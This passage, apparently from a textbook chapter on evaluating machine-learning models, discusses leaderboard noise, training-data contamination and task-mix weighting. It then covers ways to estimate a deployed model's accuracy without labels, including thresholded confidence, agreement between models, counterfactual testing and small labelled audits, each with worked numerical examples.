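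Patel and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and calls the result only suggestive. An approximate interval for the planning correlation is 0.36 to 0.87.

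With 11 tasks, chance alone can rearrange a ranking. Each task is worth about nine points, so the public leader fell by the equivalent of three tasks. If a team has a 55% chance of solving each task, its score has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/11), or 15 points. If the teams' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of one score is 10²/(10² + 15²), or 0.31. Two such tests of the same teams should have roughly that correlation. A correlation of 0.31 is well inside the execution interval, so the hidden tasks could have come from the same distribution as the public ones.

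*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes treating a correlation below 0.85 as a sign that rankings do not transfer. The execution result fails that standard because its whole interval is below 0.85. But with 11 tasks, the correlation would usually fall below 0.85 even without distribution shift, so the threshold makes sense only after a correction for noise, like the one used for past A/B tests.

Selection may explain part of the fall in planning scores, because teams could submit up to 50 times and the organisers took each team's best public result. If a team submits five equally good versions whose scores have independent errors with a standard error of 15 points, its best score will be about 17 points too high on average. Selection alone cannot explain the fall, because the organisers chose execution entries in the same way and those scores hardly fell. The hidden tasks may have been relatively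 easier for the execution track.

The public planning scores also did little to separate good entries from ordinary ones. An entry almost identical to the organisers' starter template reached the top public score of 72.7, as did an entry with a prompt about 12 times as long.

The final ranking also depended on the scoring formula, which gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden score. A third component was supposed to count for 10%, but the organisers measured it from 0 to 1 while the other two ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

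*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that developers should judge leaderboards by predictive validity, which it measures as the correlation between rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It proposes three increasingly difficult tests: tasks held out at random, a whole type of equipment held out, and reworded versions of the same task. It also cites rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six other agent benchmarks.

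A correlation describes a benchmark, though, so it cannot rank individual agents. To rank them, the paper suggests taking each agent's average score and subtracting penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results across tasks. The paper does not fit the weights or show that this score predicts performance better than the average does.

### Training cutoffs as time splits

Public benchmark tasks and their solutions can also end up in the text a language model learns from, which is collected up to a date called the training cutoff. This form of leakage is usually called contamination. It is unlikely to explain the results above, because LLaMA-3-70B came out before the competition's benchmark. But it is a serious concern when newer models are tested on older tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recalled the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities from their code changes.

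A model's training cutoff acts as an unplanned time split. Tasks published after the cutoff are new to the model, provided that the developer has not trained it further on later text and it has no web access during the test. The solutions must also have been published after the cutoff, because a benchmark released in 2026 can consist of software bugs that developers fixed publicly in 2022.

A lower score on later tasks does not prove contamination, because the later tasks may be harder. Testing a second model with an earlier cutoff, such as the end of June instead of the end of December, can help separate the two explanations.

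| | Tasks from January to June | Tasks from July to December | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff in December | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Model B, cutoff in June | 75% | 59% | 16 points |

Model A could not have seen either set, so its fall of 8 points suggests that the later tasks are harder. Model B could have seen the first set, and its score fell by 8 points more than A's. That difference is an estimate of how much contamination raised B's earlier score. B still scores higher on the later tasks, but its lead is 7 points instead of 15. The estimate assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same amount, which is less plausible when one model is close to 0% or 100%.

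This comparison resembles the earlier one between an old model and a retrained model, except that a language model with a recent cutoff may have memorised answers. It may also have legitimate new information, for example about an updated programming library, just as a malware detector retrained on recent apps has legitimate information about new malware. Memorisation and new information could both contribute to the 8 points.

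### What an average score leaves out

Even with fresh tasks, a benchmark score can leave out qualities that matter in use. Coding benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests, while a project's maintainers also consider whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. Suppose agent A passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers would merge 60% of those solutions, while agent B passes on 60 tasks and maintainers would merge 45% of those. B has the higher benchmark score, but A produces 30 solutions that maintainers would merge and B produces 27.

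Testing a model only once on each task can also hide inconsistency. Suppose two models each get 97% of tasks right on a single try. If the first always fails on the same 3% of tasks, it will get the other 97% right five times in a row. If the second has a 3% chance of failing on any try, it will get only 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of tasks right five times in a row. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but they have to check all of the second model's work.

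An average also depends on how often each kind of task appears. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models the case of an organisation that chooses an AI system by its benchmark score but uses it for a different mix of tasks. AI systems are often very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem similar, which Gans calls jagged intelligence. If b is a task type's share of the benchmark, u is its share of the organisation's work and L is the system's loss on it, then

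loss in use − benchmark loss = Σ (u − b)L

The difference is positive when the organisation mostly uses the system for tasks that it handles badly. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three task types, and two systems have these error rates:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 2% | 12% |
| Summarising documents | 6% | 12% |
| Checking invoices | 25% | 12% |
| Benchmark average | 11% | 12% |
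| Firm that mostly writes emails (70%, 20%, 10%) | 5.1% | 12% |
| Firm that mostly checks invoices (10%, 20%, 70%) | 18.9% | 12% |

System 1 has the better benchmark score, but the firm that mostly checks invoices would make fewer errors with System 2. Halving System 1's error rate on invoices would lower its average error rate by 4.2 points on the benchmark, 8.75 points at this firm and only 1.25 points at the other firm.

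Gans therefore recommends that providers publish results by task type, so that organisations can apply their own weights. Gans also examines when an organisation should study its own mix of tasks before committing to a system. Reweighting the results in this way is importance weighting with task types as the inputs, and it has the same limitation. The result is accurate only if the firm's invoices are about as difficult as the benchmark's. If they are in a different language or format, the firm needs to check a sample of its own invoices.

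## Estimating error after deployment without labels

A firm can have someone check a sample of its invoices, but some predictions can't be checked until later. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and of a loan default only months after lending. The inputs and the model's predictions are available immediately, so monitoring teams try to learn what they can from those.

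Teams use unlabelled data to check whether the inputs have changed (shift detection) and to estimate the model's current accuracy (performance estimation). These tasks are easy to confuse, and a team that uses shift detection to judge accuracy may retrain a model that still works or keep one that has failed.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

A two-sample test compares old inputs with new ones and calculates how often a difference at least this large would occur if both came from the same distribution. Suppose 25% of a hospital's patients were 65 or older last year and 26% are this year. With 1,000 patients from each year, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 from each year, the standard error is 0.19 points, and the same difference is more than five standard errors from zero.

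With enough data, a test will flag almost any real change, even one that barely affects the model's error rate. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the model was wrong about 5% of younger patients and 11% of older ones. If one more patient in every hundred were older, its error rate would rise only from 6.5% to 6.56%.

Testing each input separately can also miss changes in how inputs combine. A team can instead train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and test it on held-out records, as when estimating the divergence for the adaptation bound. If nothing has changed, the classifier's expected accuracy on 2,000 held-out records, half of them new, is 50%, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so an accuracy of 54% is strong evidence of a change.

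The same classifier can supply importance weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new records and gives a record a probability h of being new, that record's estimated weight is h/(1 − h). For older patients in the covariate shift example, h is 0.75 and the weight is 3, as before.

Some tools measure the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, present a software library that uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

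√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.01 when the share of older patients rises from 25% to 26%, and 0.43 when the share rises from 25% to 75%. Larger samples make the estimate of the distance more precise but do not inflate it.

The distance between inputs doesn't measure the change in error. If the share of older patients fell from 25% to 15%, the distance would rise but the model's error rate would drop to 5.9%. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers rely on such measures even though these measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

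A change in the labels alone cannot be detected from the inputs. Suppose a model uses admission records to predict each patient's risk of dying within a month, and a new drug then halves that risk for every patient. The distribution of admission records stays the same, so the distributions of the model's predictions and confidence do too. A test that looks for changes in these distributions with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, even though patients with a predicted risk of 20% now have an actual risk of 10%.

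### Average thresholded confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy on new data is the average confidence, which is correct if the model is calibrated on those data. But neural networks are often overconfident, and a team can recalibrate them only on labeled data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

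1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation cases.
2. Choose a threshold such that the share of validation cases with confidence above it equals that accuracy.
3. Report the share of new cases with confidence above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Here is an example with ten cases of each kind, in order of confidence.

| Validation confidence | Prediction | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
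| 0.99 | Right | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | Right | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.91 |
| 0.92 | Right | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 0.79 |
| 0.86 | Right | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | Right | 0.68 |
| 0.74 | Right | 0.63 |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 0.57 |
| 0.58 | Right | 0.52 |

The model is right in eight of the ten validation cases, and eight validation cases have confidence above 0.70, so the threshold is 0.70. Six of the ten new cases are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence would give an estimate of 76%.

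The method does not assume that every case above the threshold is right. For any set of cases,

accuracy = share above − share above and wrong + share below and right

In the validation cases, the wrong prediction at 0.90 and the right one at 0.58 cancel out. The 60% estimate is correct if such exceptions also cancel out in the new cases. But the new data might include an unfamiliar kind of patient whom the model confidently misdiagnoses. If three of the six cases above the threshold are wrong and one of the four below is right, accuracy is 40%.

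Garg and colleagues prove that the exceptions still cancel out in a simple model with one reliable input and one spurious input, even if the spurious input's relation to the label changes. The proof no longer holds if the cases with the strongest reliable signal are missing from the new data, and the method can then overestimate accuracy.

In their experiments, a version that also uses the probabilities of the less likely answers had an average error of 0.8 percentage points on new collections of ImageNet photographs and 2.7 points on satellite images. The average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four tasks where the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data, such as new breeds within a known class of animal.

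The impossibility results for domain adaptation apply here too, so no refinement can make the method work for every shift. In the earlier prevalence example, the model flagged 12.5% of hospital patients and 5.75% of clinic patients, a drop that is consistent with two different shifts. Under pure label shift, the model's error rate at the clinics is 5.1% and its precision is 14%. If instead flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be sick as at the hospital, its error rate is 4.2% and its precision is 64%.

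### Agreement between models

A team with several models can also compare their predictions. Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy on new data often rises linearly with their accuracy on old data, but fitting that line requires labels from both. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement between two neural networks, the share of cases on which they give the same answer, often follows almost the same line. A team can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate the line for accuracy.

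Suppose the hospital has three networks. The three pairs of networks agree on 88%, 90% and 95% of hospital cases and on 80%, 82% and 90% of clinic cases. On the probit scale, each pair's agreement falls by about 0.35. If accuracy falls by the same amount on that scale, a network that is 93.5% accurate at the hospital will be about 88% accurate at the clinics.

The estimate requires the accuracies to lie close to a line and the agreement line to have the same slope and offset. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched for neural networks but differed for other kinds of model, such as random forests. They suggest first checking whether agreement follows a line, because on the datasets where it did not, accuracy did not either. The table gives the average error in percentage points for their more accurate version, which needs at least three models.

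| New data | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.99 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras at other sites | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A team could have spotted the problem with the last two datasets from the low R². A team with only one network can use versions saved during its training, though these gave slightly less accurate estimates.

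A high R² is less reassuring. If all the networks recognise collapsed lungs by their chest tubes, they will still agree at a hospital where the tubes are no longer informative, even though their accuracy has fallen. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes that when accuracy falls, the method works only if the models also agree much less on the new data. Networks adapted from the same pretrained model may share too many errors for their agreement to fall that much. If only the labels change, agreement stays the same.

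### How accurate the estimates are in recent tests

More recently, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on three image classification tasks with 197 shifts. Thresholded confidence had an average error of 4.4 points across the tasks. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced this to 3.5 points, because a single threshold suits common classes better than rare ones.

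Only seven of the 197 shifts were natural, all of them collections of skin images from other institutions. The rest were artificial distortions such as blur. Estimates of other metrics were also much worse than estimates of accuracy. For F1, the best existing method was off by 20.6 points on average, and a combination of methods by Li and colleagues was still off by 14.8 points.

In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on natural changes over time. They trained five kinds of model on US census data from 2015 for tasks such as predicting income, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and tested them on 36,557 batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. They divided each estimation error by the standard error of the metric on a batch of that size. Even someone who knew the model's true accuracy would have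 an average error of about 0.8 on this scale, because results on single batches vary by chance.

| Estimator | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Thresholded confidence estimated accuracy barely better than assuming no change did, and it estimated AUC and F1 worse. Using it for those two metrics has no good justification, because the exceptions cancel out only for accuracy. The calibrated method counts a flagged case with a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false positive, so it can estimate any metric based on such counts. PAPE, the researchers' own method, does the same after recalibrating the model with importance weights.

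For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is 0.9 points, so even assuming that performance had not changed would give an error of only about 1.4 points. Most of the changes in the test are therefore small. PAPE's advantage was greatest where performance had changed a lot, but PAPE assumes covariate shift and fails under concept drift. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

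Which estimator works best also depends on the data. In experiments on synthetic data, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that plain average confidence often beat more complex methods, but the best choice varied greatly from case to case. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that several earlier estimators were least accurate when model performance had changed a lot, which is when a team most needs a good estimate.

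### Separating population changes from data faults

Inputs can change because the population has changed or because software has recorded it wrongly. Suppose a music service has 900 active subscribers and 100 who have stopped listening. Half of the inactive subscribers and 4% of the active ones will cancel. A model flags everyone with no recorded listening, so its precision is 50%. Then a faulty database join sets the recorded listening of 450 active subscribers to zero. The model now flags 550 people, of whom 68 will cancel, so its precision falls to 12%. Importance weighting still estimates 50% because it treats all 550 as inactive.

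Leest and colleagues demonstrated this problem on real data from a music service. When they simulated a true fall in listening, importance weighting estimated F1 with an error of 0.01. When they simulated a failed join, its error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. A method based on optimal transport, which matches new records to similar old ones and copies their labels, had an error of 0.41 for the true fall and 0.05 for the failed join.

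Their remedy, counterfactual model testing, recreates both kinds of change on old data with known labels. The team uses software logs to find which step has changed, for example by counting failed joins. It introduces the same fault into the old records, then weights these records to match the new population, using only inputs that the fault has not affected. Finally, it runs the model on the altered records and scores it against the known labels. Repeating the test with one fault removed estimates how much repairing that fault would help.

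Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on data about music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The population differences in these data were real, but the researchers added the faults, which were missing values, out-of-date inputs and changed calculations. The table gives the average estimation error, in points, when values were missing.

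| Data and metric | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Counterfactual testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, accuracy | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| TableShift, F1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Music subscriptions, accuracy | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Music subscriptions, F1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Loan defaults, F1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Counterfactual testing did best in five of the six rows, but its F1 estimate for music subscriptions was off by almost 7 points. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had specified exactly which fault was present. In a separate experiment with four simultaneous faults, the method's error grew as the researchers left more of them unspecified.

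A simulated 12-week deployment on the music data shows how the method might be useful and where it fails. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of subscribers, but the method correctly indicated that repairing it would help little. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply and the method did not detect it. The drop coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate and would have happened without the added faults. The service would not have discovered the problem until the labels arrived 37 days later.

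### Small labelled audits

Li and colleagues recommend checking estimates against a small labelled sample when the relation between the model's confidence and its correctness may have changed. To do this, a team draws cases at random from current use, has experts label them, and counts the model's errors. This check needs no assumption about the type of shift.

Suppose a model was 90% accurate when the team deployed it, and the team wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The corresponding points on the standard bell curve are 1.645 and 0.842, so the required number of labels is approximately

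n = ((1.645 · √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 · √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 250

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels for 80% chance of detection | Labels for 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 2,070 |
| 85% | 250 | 360 |
| 80% | 70 | 100 |

With only 100 labels, the team would miss a fall to 85% about half the time. The calculation treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure came from a sample no larger than the audit, each sample would need about 540 labels. Running this test every month for a year would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 46%, even if accuracy never changed.

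A modest number of labels can match the error of some label-free estimates. For a model with 85% accuracy, about 40 random labels give an estimate with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, the same as thresholded confidence had in the tests by Li and colleagues. Matching thresholded confidence's error of 0.8 points on new ImageNet photographs would take almost 1,300 labels.

The cases chosen for labeling must be a random sample, because cases that get labeled in the normal course of work are often unrepresentative. For example, a bank's investigators may check only the transactions that its fraud model flags. If fraudsters find a way to avoid being flagged, the investigators' labels will not include the fraud that the model misses.

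| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, prediction right | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Not flagged, prediction right | 8,400 of 9,000 | 7,900 of 9,000 |
| Accuracy on all transactions | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on investigated transactions | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy estimated from the investigators' labels is wrong and does not show the fall, however many labels they collect. A random sample of all transactions would include flagged and unflagged ones in their true proportions, so the model's expected accuracy on it would be 90% before the change and 85% after it.

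Investigators already check every flagged transaction, so the bank only has to audit a random sample of the others. Overall accuracy is 0.1 times the accuracy on flagged transactions plus 0.9 times the accuracy on the rest. In this example, detecting the fall this way takes about 150 extra labels instead of about 250.

Measuring recall is harder when positives are rare. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 250 patients will contain only about two or three cases. The team can sample more heavily among patients with high scores if it records each patient's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. For example, a patient with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 patients.

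An audit is quick only if experts can determine the correct labels on request, as a radiologist can by reading an X-ray. A lender cannot know today whether a borrower will default next year, so it has to rely on label-free estimates until then. It can save each month's estimate and compare it with the actual error once the outcomes are known, to learn how far to trust later estimates.
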